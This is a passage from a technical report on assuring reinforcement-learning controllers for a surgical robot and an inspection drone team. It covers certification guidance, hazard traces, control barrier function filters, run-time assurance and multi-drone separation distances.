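| B | The applicant has tested the main disturbances | Highly faithful, with a safeguard for when the real machine performs unexpectedly | No temporary "bad" states | New certification |
| A | Real operations or a high-fidelity simulator, with all disturbances tested | Training uses real data from the machine | Safeguards and contingency plans for undesirable actions | New certification after any change |

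A temporary "bad" state is one the policy accepts because it leads to a better one. In example B, a drone might briefly fly too close to the wires to get a clearer photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that forbidding such states also restricts exploration, which can lead the policy to learn worse actions.

They also require applicants to justify their choice of algorithm. Tabular methods store a value for each action in each state, so an engineer can inspect the whole table, but they only work for small problems. Neural networks can handle larger problems but can't be fully inspected. At levels A and B, an applicant who uses a neural network must restrict the policy to state-action combinations that have already been tested.

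That restriction is hard to apply to a robot because the same state almost never recurs. The surgical policy of Hu and colleagues has a state of six numbers. Dividing each number into only ten ranges gives a million combinations, even before adding any information about tissue. The developer would have to decide how close to a tested state is close enough, and the guidelines don't specify a distance. At level B, they also require a full analysis of all states and actions in the training environment, which the researchers themselves say is possible only with tabular methods.

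The required documents include the usual software plans and test results, plus the network's structure, weights and training settings. The applicant may also have to supply the replay buffer, a store of past experience that some algorithms learn from, and the critic, a second network that estimates future reward. The applicant must analyse the simulator and the policy's response time. The list does not name the reward function or the random seed, though the training code would normally contain both.

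Example B would probably be at TU Delft level B, because the levels depend on how bad the worst outcome would be and a falling drone can kill someone. Under SORA, the same operation is only at SAIL II because few people live under the power line. The TU Delft guidelines would therefore require much more evidence than SORA for the same flight.

Ribeiro and colleagues did not include a case study. They leave applying the framework and developing benchmarks for simulators to future work. Their paper doesn't show how much compliance would cost or whether it would catch an unsafe policy.

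### AMLAS and its version for reinforcement learning

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, University of York, 2021) describes a more general process for collecting evidence during development and provides templates for turning that evidence into a safety argument. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts this process to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

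The six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. The largest change is in the data stage. In supervised learning this stage produces data sets, but in AMLAS-RL it produces three plans:

- The **training plan** describes the simulator, how episodes start and end, and what the developers will record.
- The **internal test plan** describes how the developers will evaluate their own policies.
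- The **verification plan** describes how a separate team will look for failures. The developers do not see it during development.

AMLAS's four criteria for data still apply. The simulator must reproduce real dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating conditions (completeness) and supply inputs like those from the real sensors (relevance). The training plan must return to states often enough for the policy to learn from them (balance). The developers also log their design choices, including the reward function.

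Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle with 48 range-sensor inputs and two outputs, the speeds of its wheels. The vehicle had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in eight unsafe zones. Its reward rose as it approached the goal and fell by 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and by 10 for a collision.

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 tests | Verifiers' 500 random tests | Verifiers' 250 tests starting near the obstacle |
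|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 per mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | No more than 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed every random test but missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the data stage. The verifiers also built a simplified probability model of the vehicle from 5,000 further trials, and it met the requirements too. Only the tests near the obstacle gave the team a reason to return to the data stage.

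The case study also shows how easily a record can overstate what the tests established. The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on every mission, but the test result is an average of 15.9 steps, which is possible even if many missions exceed 20. The goal rate is also too close to its limit to show whether the policy meets it. With 1,000 trials, a result of 60.2% is consistent with a true rate from about 57% to 63%, and the 57.6% near the obstacle could also be due to chance.

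The formulas also contain a slip. The definition of the vehicle's state uses 2 for a collision and 3 for reaching the goal, but the formal requirements swap the two numbers. Read literally, the requirements call for a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results make the intended meaning clear, but in a real submission someone other than the writer should check each link.

AMLAS-RL is stronger on process, because it separates the verifiers from the developers and records the reward. The TU Delft guidelines are more specific about retraining and differences between the simulated and real machine, and their requirements become stricter as the possible harm increases. A developer could use AMLAS-RL to organise the work and the TU Delft requirements as a checklist.

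Neither paper specifies how many training runs are needed, how much the runs may differ or how closely a simulator must match reality. Neither reports a trial on a physical machine, although Imrie and colleagues plan one with a wheeled robot. For example B, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the subject because it demonstrates its own framework, SAFE-RL, on three applications in small drones.

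### What the FDA asks for

The developer of example A has to write its records for the FDA. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software functions, the agency recommends that a submission describe the model's inputs, outputs and structure, how the developer trained it, where the training and test data came from, and how well those data represent the intended patients. The agency also recommends reporting results for relevant groups of patients, such as different age groups.

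Much of the documentation the FDA asks for assumes labelled data, including the reference standard (the best available version of the right answer) and details of how experts labelled the data. For a tumour detector, the reference standard might be a biopsy result. Retraction has no single right movement, so the developer has to propose outcomes to measure, such as contacts with the vessel, peak force and how long the surgeon had a clear view.

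The ten advisory principles of good machine learning practice raise the same difficulty. The FDA issued them with the Canadian and British regulators in 2021, and an international forum of device regulators published a revised version in January 2025. One principle is to keep training and test data independent, and another is to use suitable reference standards. Others fit a control policy with little adjustment, including testing in clinically relevant conditions and judging the performance of the human and the AI together.

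A policy trained entirely in simulation can still depend on patient data. If the developer builds the simulated anatomy from the scans of 40 patients, the FDA can reasonably ask who they were and whether they resemble the people the robot will treat. The developer should reserve some of these patients for testing and keep all their scans out of training, because two simulated operations based on the same scan are not independent, even if the lighting and breathing differ.

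If the developer used imitation learning, the expert's recorded action serves as a label, so it makes sense that the FDA asks how many surgeons took part, how experienced they were and what happened when they disagreed.

The FDA's 2023 guidance on software in device submissions is final but not binding, and it does not depend on labels. Because a fault in example A could kill or seriously injure a patient, the developer would need the "enhanced" level of documentation, which includes a detailed design specification and records of unit and integration tests.

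### A worked trace for example A

A developer can connect the hazard analysis to these records by following one requirement through training. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to reinforcement learning, describes this as a cycle in which analysts find a scenario that leads to a loss, developers change the training, and the analysts examine the new policy.

*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (2025), a presentation from SERC, a US systems engineering research centre, gives the example of a policy that had to keep a minimum separation. The policy succeeded in every baseline test, but in only 90% of tests with a new type of obstacle and 55% in heavy wind. After the developers added wind to the training, its success rate in heavy wind rose to 95%.

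The following trace uses invented results.

| Link | Entry for example A |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H-1: the instrument touches the vessel |
| Unsafe command | The policy moves the tip towards the vessel when there is no room to stop |
| System requirement | At a measured distance of 6 mm or less, the arm must not accept a command that brings the tip closer |
| Policy requirement | The policy gives such a command in fewer than 1 in 1,000 operations |
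| Training constraint | An operation costs 1 if it contains any such command and 0 otherwise, and the average cost must stay below 0.001 |
| Training scenarios | Varied anatomy, a vessel that moves at up to 5 mm/s, images up to 0.2 seconds old, 1 mm of camera error, and a start near the vessel in 20% of operations |
| Training runs | Ten seeds, all on record. The developers choose one policy, version 1.0 |
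| Test by a separate team | 3,000 random operations and 3,000 in which pulling on the tissue drags the vessel along, each with a different anatomy |
| First result | No forbidden commands in the random operations, but 41 operations with one in the targeted set. **Fail** |
| Cause | In training, pulling on tissue had never moved the vessel |
| Change | The simulator now attaches the vessel to the tissue in 30% of operations. Retraining produces version 1.1 |
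| Second result | No forbidden commands in 6,000 new operations, half of them targeted. **Pass** |

The arm's limiter would block the forbidden commands anyway, but each block interrupts the retraction. The policy requirement keeps such interruptions rare.

The training constraint lets the developer set the acceptable violation rate instead of guessing how many points to deduct for each violation, as an ordinary penalty requires. Training looks for the highest expected total reward among policies with E[*C*] < 0.001, where *C*, the cost of one operation, is 1 if the operation includes a violation and 0 otherwise. The average of *C* is therefore the share of operations with a violation. The program subtracts λ*C* from the total reward and raises the weight λ for as long as the average cost is too high.

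A method like this learns slowly from rare events. If violations occur in 1 in 1,000 operations, a run of 10,000 contains only about ten. The developer might therefore set the violation threshold at 8 mm in training, where violations are more common, and test at 6 mm. Meeting the constraint during training does not prove that the final policy meets it, so the trace needs separate tests.

Version 1.1 also has to be retested against every other requirement, because a policy that has learned to avoid a moving vessel may now let the tissue slip (hazard H-3).

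A reviewer should also read the trace backwards, from the reward code to the hazards. This can reveal a reward term that isn't based on any requirement, such as a bonus for finishing quickly, which might train the policy to move fast near the vessel.

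## Limiting what the policy can do

In the trace for example A, version 1.1 of the policy gave no forbidden commands in 6,000 simulated operations. It could still give one in the next operation, so developers also restrict what a policy can do, during training or while it runs. The table lists five ways to do this, roughly from least to most dependent on the policy having learned the right behaviour.

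| Method | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Nothing about any particular action | Not applicable |
| Constrained training | The average rate of violations stays below a limit | Training succeeded, and real use resembles the simulator |
| Forbidden actions | The policy cannot choose an action on the list | The remaining actions are safe in every state |
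| A filter on each command | The machine stays in a safe set of states | Errors and delays stay within known bounds, and a safe command always exists |
| Run-time assurance | A trusted controller takes over before the machine reaches a limit | The monitor reacts in time, and the trusted controller can cope from there |

Developers often combine these methods.

### Penalties and constrained training

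A penalty during training discourages bad behaviour but does not prevent it. Sayyed and Sinha (2026), in *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, trained a policy to recover a simulated F-18 fighter from a spin. The episode ended with a 1,000-point penalty if the aircraft left its permitted flight envelope or strayed far from the target. The trained policy earned about 33,000 to 37,000 points per episode, so the penalty was only about 3% of the total. Most of the deterrent came from losing the points that could still be earned in the episode, so it weakened as the episode neared its end.

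Even when it succeeds, the constrained training used in example A limits only the average violation rate across patients. Suppose one patient in 2,000 has an artery in an unusual place. A policy that hit the artery in all of those patients, and never touched a vessel in anyone else, would have a violation rate of 0.0005, which is half the limit of 0.001. The developer could set a separate limit for each group of patients, but only for groups it has thought of and can simulate.

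Both methods also let the policy make mistakes while it learns. These mistakes do no harm in a simulator, but they rule out using either method alone to train a policy on a patient.

### Forbidden actions

A developer can instead remove dangerous actions from the policy's choices. A shield is a program that does this while the policy is running. In example A, a shield could remove every action that brings the tip closer to the vessel once the distance is 6 mm or less. The difficulty is showing that the remaining actions are safe, including that none of them leads to a state with no safe action left.

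Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, solve this problem for a simulated 1.5 kg quadcopter that has to fly to a point and hover. Every tenth of a second, their policy chooses one of 81 conventional controllers rather than commanding the motors itself. The controllers differ in how strongly they correct errors.

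The safety argument depends on a single number,

*V* = *z*ᵀ*Pz*,

where *z* is a list of 14 errors in position, speed and other quantities, and *P* is a fixed matrix that weights them. *V* works like height in a bowl. Tsai and colleagues prove that, at the rim of the bowl, none of the 81 controllers lets *V* increase. All 81 share the same bowl, so the policy can switch between them at any time and in any order without leaving it. The proof does not depend on the reward or on how well training went. In 700 simulated flights, some starting at 90% of the limit on *V*, the quadcopter always stayed inside, even when a program picked controllers at random.

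For comparison, Tsai and colleagues trained a policy on another 81 controllers. Each controller was stable by itself, but the calculation found no single *V* that worked for all of them. Both policies were safe in every test under normal conditions. When the sensor data arrived 60 milliseconds late, the policy with the certified controllers was still safe in every run, but the policy with the uncertified controllers was safe in only 2%. It still reached its target on time in 81.5% of the delayed runs, so a test that measured only arrival would have missed most of the unsafe runs.

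The proof assumes an exact model of the quadcopter, no delay and motors that never reach their limits. The result with a 60-millisecond delay is therefore an experimental finding, not part of the guarantee. With a 100-millisecond delay, neither policy stayed safe. The guarantee also covers only the 14 errors, not obstacles such as a power line. All the tests were simulated, and learning reduced the average hovering error only modestly, from 13.3 mm with one fixed controller to 10.9 mm.

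Some shields are much weaker than the name suggests. *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (Iscan and Temiz, 2026) adds a learned supervisor to the autopilot of a simulated fixed-wing drone. The supervisor can make small changes to the autopilot's target speed, altitude and heading, or leave them alone. The average path error over 20 scenarios fell from 339 m to 45 m, although airspeed errors rose. But the shield that checks these changes can admit one that fails its safety tests if it scores at least as well as doing nothing, and the program skips the shield in some severe disturbances. Iscan and Temiz do not claim a formal guarantee. A reviewer should ask for the exceptions to any shield, because they may apply when conditions are worst.

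### Correcting each command

A robot arm can move at any speed within a range, so forbidden actions are awkward to list. A filter instead checks each command and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe one. Many filters use a control barrier function to decide which commands are safe.

Let *h* be a function of the state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. In example A, *h* can be the distance between the tip and the vessel, minus a margin. The filter has to stop *h* from falling below zero, so it limits how fast *h* can fall:

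d*h*/d*t* + α*h* ≥ 0.

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is a positive number that the developer chooses. Under this condition, *h* can fall no faster than α*h*. It can fall quickly when there is plenty of room, slowly when there is little, and not at all when *h* is zero.

To see why this is enough, multiply *h* by e^(α*t*). The product changes at the rate e^(α*t*)(d*h*/d*t* + α*h*), which the condition keeps at zero or above. The product therefore never decreases, which means that

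*h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0) e^(−α*t*).

If *h* starts at zero or above, it can never become negative.

The filter now needs to know how a command affects *h*. For many machines, engineers can write the change in the state *x* as

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*a*,

where *f* describes how the machine would move without a command and *g* describes the effect of the action *a*. The filter then solves this problem at every step:

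minimise ‖*a* − *a*ₚ‖² subject to ∇*h* · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*a*) + α*h* ≥ 0,

where *a*ₚ is the policy's command and ∇*h* (the gradient) describes how *h* changes with each part of the state. The left side of the constraint is the earlier condition written in terms of the command. If the policy's command already satisfies it, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that does.

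### The vessel calculation

Suppose the tip in example A is 5 mm from the vessel, the margin is 2 mm and α is 2 per second. Then *h* is 3 mm, and the tip may approach at up to 2 × 3 = 6 mm/s. If the policy commands 10 mm/s towards the vessel and 5 mm/s sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 6 mm/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

That calculation assumes perfect information. The next table adds the errors from the hazard analysis one at a time, with an image that is 0.2 seconds old.

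| What the filter also allows for | *h* | Limit on the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 mm | Approach at up to 6 mm/s |
| The camera may be wrong by 1 mm | 2 mm | Approach at up to 4 mm/s |
| The tip has moved closer at 4 mm/s since the image | 1.2 mm | Approach at up to 2.4 mm/s |
| Breathing may be moving the vessel towards the tip at 5 mm/s | 0.2 mm | Retreat at 4.6 mm/s or more |

In the last row, the vessel may have moved 1 mm since the image was taken, which leaves 0.2 mm. The gap must not close faster than 0.4 mm/s, but the vessel alone could be closing it at 5 mm/s, so the tip has to back away. Up-to-date readings from the arm's joints would remove the third row's allowance, but the tip would still have to retreat at 3 mm/s. A newer image or a prediction of the patient's breathing would help more.

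The hazard analysis prohibited the tip from coming within 6 mm of the vessel, because it might arrive at 20 mm/s. A barrier function slows the tip gradually, so it can work closer to the vessel when conditions allow. The developer would have to rewrite the 6 mm requirement before relying on this.

Choosing α is a compromise because a small value slows the tip early, while a large one lets it approach fast and brake late. When Hu and colleagues raised α from 5 to 25 in a simulated path-following test, the average safe margin fell from 99 mm to 48 mm. They warn that too high a value leaves too little room to correct for delays or model errors. The filter's step time also limits α. At 20 steps a second, any value above 20 would let the tip travel farther than the remaining margin in a single step.

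The calculation also assumes that the arm changes speed at once. This is nearly true at a few millimetres per second but not for a drone at 10 m/s. In example B, the developer can build the stopping distance from the hazard analysis into the function:

*h* = *d* − (0.5*v* + *v*²/8 + 2),

where *d* is the distance to the wires in metres and *v* is the speed towards them. When the drone brakes at its full 4 m/s², the distance it needs shrinks at least as fast as the actual distance, so *h* does not fall. Full braking is therefore always a permitted command, and the filter cannot run out of options as long as the brakes perform as assumed.

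### Tests of a surgical filter

Hu and colleagues tested a filter of this kind with surgical policies. They did not have exact formulas for *f* and *g*, so they trained a neural network on 100 demonstrations of each task to predict the arm's motion, then measured the network's largest errors. The filter subtracts an allowance for the error in the predicted rate of change and requires the condition to hold for every state within the prediction error of the measured state.

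The filter enforces two constraints. The spatial constraint keeps the instrument's tip out of a no-go zone shaped like a sphere or a cylinder. The behavioural constraint keeps the arm near states in the demonstrations, because the network's predictions are unreliable elsewhere.

Hu and colleagues used the filter with three controllers:

- DEX is the reinforcement learning policy that also learns from demonstrations.
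- The diffusion policy is an imitation learning policy that starts with a random action and refines it in steps.
- The path follower is a conventional controller that tracks a planned path, using the learned model of the arm.

Each controller performed four tasks in a simulator, with a no-go zone in the way: reaching for a needle, picking up a needle, retrieving gauze and moving a block between pegs. The table shows the lowest and highest results across the eight combinations of task and zone, with 60 runs of each.

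| Controller | Violations without filter | Violations with filter | Safe successes without filter | Safe successes with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEX | 50–98% | 0% | 0–50% | 55–100% |
| Diffusion policy | 58–100% | 0–18% | 0–42% | 12–97% |
| Path follower | 47–100% | 0–17% | 0–17% | 20–100% |

A safe success is a run that completed the task without entering the zone. The filter made every controller much safer and removed all of DEX's violations. But zero violations in 60 runs is still compatible with a true violation rate of about 5%, which would not meet example A's requirement of fewer than one operation in 1,000.

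Hu and colleagues prove that the filter keeps a robot safe if it starts safe, provided that the real errors stay within the measured ones and the filter finds a permitted command at every step. In the runs that still had violations, at least one of these assumptions must have failed, or the software did not implement the theory exactly. The size of the model's error does not by itself explain the pattern of violations. When reaching for a needle around a cylinder, the diffusion policy had a smaller error than DEX but violated the zone in 12% of runs.

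The diffusion policy often stayed out of the zone without finishing the task. When violations did not count, it picked up the needle in 99% of runs. With the filter on and a cylinder in the way, it picked up the needle without entering the zone in 12% of runs, entered the zone in 5%, and stayed out but failed in the other 83%. The filter had probably pushed it into situations its training did not prepare it for. During surgery, an instrument that stops making progress may itself create a risk.

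Hu and colleagues also ran DEX on a physical da Vinci Research Kit to pick up needles and gauze. DEX entered the no-go zone in all ten trials without the filter and in none with it. Ten trials are enough to show that the filter works on real hardware but too few to show that violations are rare. In another physical test, on a model of a lung, the filter steered the path follower around a sphere representing blood vessels.

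In all these tests, the researchers gave the filter the location of the no-go zone, and the zone did not move. They left detecting zones by camera to future work. The constraint also applied only to the instrument's tip, so it would not stop the shaft from pressing on something. Example A is considerably harder because the filter must find a moving vessel in soft tissue.

### Run-time assurance

A filter adjusts the policy's commands, but run-time assurance can transfer control from the policy to a simpler controller that the developer has assured by ordinary methods. The switch happens when a monitor detects that the machine is too close to a limit. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to a 1998 proposal called the simplex architecture, which a later author described as using "simplicity to control complexity".

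ASTM, an American standards organisation, has a standard for this approach in drones, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Engineers usually call it F3269. It divides the system into five parts:

| Part | What it does | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the job but lacks conventional assurance | The learned policy |
| Input manager | Checks data before the trusted parts use them | Compares satellite positions with motion sensors |
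| Safety monitor | Detects that the machine is approaching a limit | Compares the distance to the wires with the distance needed to stop |
| Recovery function | Keeps the machine safe | A conventional autopilot that brakes and hovers |
| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source | Selects the policy or the autopilot |

The developer sets two limits. The machine must never cross the outer limit, and if it does, the run-time assurance has failed. Crossing the inner limit triggers the recovery function. For a drone flying towards the wires at 5 m/s, the inner limit would be about 7.6 m, the stopping distance from the hazard analysis. That distance has to allow for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery.

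The monitor may return control to the policy once the danger has passed. If it does so at the same distance at which it took over, control of a drone hovering near that distance could switch back and forth many times a second. The developer can prevent this by making the monitor wait until the drone is, say, a metre farther away.

F3269 also requires the developer to determine the system's coverage, the conditions in which both a monitor and a recovery function work. If the monitor needs positions accurate to 2 m and the autopilot can hover in winds of up to 8 m/s, the system covers only flights that meet both conditions. Nagarajan and colleagues say that developers must add another monitor or recovery function for any uncovered conditions, or forbid operation in them.

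### Why a simple monitor can carry the burden

With run-time assurance, the developer has to show that the monitor detects the danger in time and that the autopilot can stop the drone, rather than certify directly that a large network never flies into the wires. The monitor's main calculation is one line long, so an engineer can trace it to a requirement and test every branch of its code. Neither is possible with the network's weights. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes the aim as keeping any surprises that remain in the learned component from affecting safety.

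Limiting the policy with a monitor, switch and recovery function does not lower the standard of proof. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, these trusted parts need the assurance level that the policy's function would have required. If a failure of the policy's function could be catastrophic, all three parts need level A. The approach reduces the work because that level applies to a few simple programs instead of a network.

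This approach has a precedent in crewed aviation. Some US Air Force F-16s have an automatic system that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot when the path is clear. ASTM uses this as an example in which the pilot is the unassured function. The monitor needs data only on where the aircraft is going and where the ground is, regardless of why the pilot failed to pull up.

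F3269 is a voluntary standard, so the operator of example B would have to agree with the authority on how to use it. Under SORA, the recovery function should be a planned hover or landing, because cutting the motors counts as a loss of control. The developer of example A could use the architecture to argue for a lower software safety class under IEC 62304, although ASTM did not write the standard for medical devices.

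### A learned policy with a robust controller

Sayyed and Sinha use a related design for their F-18. They pair the learned policy with sliding-mode control, a conventional method that drives the aircraft's errors to zero along a chosen path, despite disturbances up to a known size. The policy acts alone while the errors in three angles stay within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees). Outside that range, the sliding-mode controller adds its own command. Unlike in F3269, the policy's command remains part of the total.

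Their stability proof requires

ζε > δ + *d*,

where ζ is 1 when the sliding-mode controller is on and 0 when it is off, ε is its minimum corrective strength, δ is the largest effect of the policy's errors and *d* is the largest disturbance. When ζ is 0, the left side is zero and the condition cannot hold. The proof therefore applies only while the sliding-mode controller is on. Inside the 3-degree range, Sayyed and Sinha rely on their observation that the policy's errors stay small.

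The 1,000 simulated recoveries started from random speeds, angles and rotation rates, with a target angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) of 20 degrees. The average final error was −0.21 degrees, and most errors were within half a degree. In a separate spin test, the combined controller recovered almost as quickly as the policy alone and moved the control surfaces more smoothly. The sliding-mode controller alone took about 8 to 10 seconds longer.

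The 1,000 runs varied the starting conditions of the recovery but not the aircraft's aerodynamics or the disturbances. The final policy came from a single training run, and the simulated actuators were simpler than real ones. The researchers tuned the settings by experiment and have not tested the controller on flight hardware. The policy tested without the sliding-mode part also lacked the extra limits on its commands, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the smoother control came from the sliding-mode part.

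### Where the protection can fail

A filter or monitor depends on accurate information. If the tissue map places the vessel 3 mm too far away, a tip measured at 5 mm from the vessel is actually 2 mm from it. The filter will calculate that the margin is adequate and let the tip move closer, and no alarm will sound. This is probably the most serious weakness in example A, because the vessel's position is likely to come from another neural network that interprets the camera image. Even if the filter lets the developer avoid certifying the policy, the developer may need the same level of confidence in the vision system.

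F3269 partly addresses this by barring the trusted parts from using unchecked data. The input manager could compare the camera's vessel position with a preoperative scan, earlier images and the rhythm of the patient's breathing. These checks can catch a sudden jump in the position but may miss a steady error. A force limit with its own sensor would still protect the tissue from a hard pull, but not the vessel from a sharp edge. The position of the power line in example B is easier to check because the line hardly moves and surveyors can map it in advance.

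Run-time assurance also needs a safe state that the system can switch to. A drone can usually hover or land, but a surgical instrument that is holding tissue may have no such option, because letting go and holding still are both dangerous according to the hazard analysis. The best recovery function may be to hold the tissue with a gentle, constant force until the surgeon takes over, and a later section considers how quickly a surgeon can do that. The developer has to test this function from every stage of the retraction. F3269 also requires a switch without harmful transients, so the change of controller must not jerk the tissue.

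Constraints can also conflict. In the vessel calculation, the tip had to retreat at 4.6 mm/s. Suppose the retreat stretches the held tissue, and the force has already reached 2.4 N, the level at which the hazard analysis requires the arm to stop pulling. No command satisfies both rules, so the filter's calculation has no solution, and some software would respond by repeating the last command or stopping. The developer must decide in advance which rule takes priority. A surgeon might prefer a small tear in the tissue to a torn vessel, but the answer depends on the operation. F3269 requires an arbitrator when several monitors might recommend different recovery functions, but it leaves the priorities to the designer. In example B, the other five drones add moving constraints, which the next section covers.

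A policy can also come to depend on its filter. If the filter is on during training and the reward doesn't account for its corrections, the policy is not penalized for heading straight for the vessel. It may then work at the edge of the permitted region in every operation, with the limiter as the only protection. The limiter in the hazard analysis fails once in 10,000 operations. If the policy instead gave a dangerous command in only one operation out of 1,000, independently of the limiter's failures, the two would coincide once in 10 million operations.

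On the physical robot, DEX depended entirely on the filter to stay out of the no-go zone, even without such training. It entered the zone every time the filter was off. Under F3269, designers should not use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function. In example A, the developer could deduct points in training for each correction, in proportion to its size, and test the policy in the simulator with the filter off. The robot should also record every correction during real operations. If corrections become more frequent, the policy or its surroundings may have changed, and the developer can investigate while the filter is still preventing harm.

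## Assuring several drones that act together

A filter can keep one drone in example B clear of the power line, but that drone must also avoid five others moving at the same time. A team can therefore be unsafe even if each drone passes every test on its own. A team of *n* drones contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could collide, or 15 for six drones and 190 for twenty. If each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of colliding during a flight, the chance of at least one collision is about 0.15% for six drones and nearly 2% for twenty.

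The drones also depend on messages that may arrive late or not at all. Because all six run the same software, a fault in it can affect the whole team.

### Training a team

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several machines that act in the same surroundings. Controlling the whole team with a single policy soon becomes impractical because each added drone multiplies the number of possible combinations of movements. If each drone chooses among nine movements, six drones have 9⁶, or 531,441, combinations at every step. A single policy would also need a reliable link to every drone.

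Many developers therefore use central training with separate execution. During training, a network called the critic estimates future reward from the positions, speeds and actions of the whole team. The policy receives only what one drone could measure, such as its own speed and the positions of nearby drones. After training, the developer discards the critic and puts a copy of the policy on each drone.

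The critic needs the extra information because the same action can succeed or fail depending on how another drone moves. Without data on that drone, training may reward or penalise the wrong action.

Good results in training don't show that the policy will work with other partners. Suppose a team of six drones learns to pass each other on the right. This rule may not be documented, because nobody wrote it. If the operator then updates three of the drones to a version that passes on the left, an old drone and an updated one may both move to the same side when they meet, even though each version had a perfect record in its own team. A drone with a weak motor can also behave in ways its partners never encountered in training. The test evidence therefore applies to a particular team, with a stated number of drones, software version and set of partner failures.

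### How far apart two drones must stay

Suppose two of the drones fly towards each other at 10 m/s each, so the gap closes at 20 m/s. If each brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. These figures, like the others in the table, are illustrative.

| Reason for the distance | Metres |
|---|---|
| Braking, 10 m for each drone | 20 |
| Half a second of delay at 20 m/s | 10 |
| Position error, 2 m for each drone | 4 |
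| Size of the drones and a safety margin | 3 |
| **Total** | **37** |

The hazard analysis assumed weaker braking, 4 m/s². At that rate braking takes 25 m and the total is 42 m.

A barrier function for the pair can include these distances:

*h* = *d* − (7 + 0.5*v* + *v*²/20),

where *d* is the distance between the drones in metres, *v* is the speed at which they approach each other, and 7 m covers position error, size and margin. A filter then limits how fast *h* can fall, as it does near the wires. When the drones are 37 m apart, they may close at 20 m/s. At 20 m apart, the limit is about 12 m/s.

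The operator can make the problem smaller by giving each drone its own stretch of the line, with wide gaps between stretches. Only the five neighbouring pairs can then come close during the inspection, and a fixed boundary keeps the two drones in each pair apart. The drones still share airspace on the way out and back.

### Safe in pairs but not in threes

Suppose one drone hovers in a corridor too narrow for swerving while two others approach it from opposite sides, each 19 m away and flying at 10 m/s. Every pair meets the formula's requirement, which is 17 m between the hovering drone and each of the others, and 37 m between the outer two, which are 38 m apart.

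But the 17 m figure is based on both drones in a pair helping, one by braking and the other by backing away. The middle drone cannot back away from both of the others. If it stays still, each of them needs 15 m to stop and ends up 4 m from it by its own measurements. The position errors could total 4 m, so the drones may touch.

*Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) proves that such traps also exist for robots that are free to swerve. At low speeds, a robot cannot move far enough sideways before the others get too close. Even if the formula assumes only a fraction θ of the real braking power, a line of more than 1 + 1/θ robots can still become trapped. For example, four robots can become trapped when θ is one half. To rule out this particular trap for six drones, θ would have to be one fifth or less, which would increase the braking distance from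 20 m to at least 100 m.

The developer of example B could instead require each drone to have room to stop by itself:

*h* = *d* − (7 + *s*₁ + *s*₂), with *s* = 0.5*u* + *u*²/10,

where *u* is a drone's own speed in any direction and *s* is its stopping distance. The gap to the hovering drone must now be 22 m instead of 17 m. If every pair meets this condition, all six drones can brake at once and no two will come closer than 7 m, so the filter always has at least one permitted command. The disadvantage is that two drones flying side by side at 10 m/s must stay 37 m apart even though the distance between them isn't changing. That is probably acceptable for a power-line inspection but would be useless for a light show.

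Some filters have slack, which means they may break a constraint slightly when no command satisfies it. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) shows why slack can be unavoidable. If robots are at rest just inside the forbidden distance, the barrier condition requires them to start separating immediately, but they need time to gain speed. Penalizing slack more heavily in the filter's calculation cannot always eliminate it. The paper instead calculates the largest possible slack in advance and enlarges the protected distance to absorb it. A reviewer should ask for that maximum, because a filter with slack can work as designed and still let two drones come too close.

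Drones can also deadlock, meaning that they stay safe but stop making progress. When two drones meet head-on, the filter slows both, and the smallest correction to each command may be to stop. They then hover until their batteries run low. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reduces this risk by adding a sideways component to the controller that the policy learns from. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) uses an indicator to decide when a deadlock needs resolving. In example B, moving sideways could take a drone towards the wires, so the developer has to test deadlock avoidance together with the other constraints.

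### Late and lost messages

The 37 m calculation assumes that each drone knows where the others are. If they report their positions by radio, each second without a message adds 10 m to the required distance, because the silent drone may have flown that far. After three seconds, the required distance is 67 m. A drone should therefore slow down as its information gets older, instead of treating the last report as current.

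A drone that stops communicating also needs a planned response that the others can predict. Many drones return to the launch point when they lose their link. If the ground station fails, all six could return at once and collide, so each needs its own return height and landing place.

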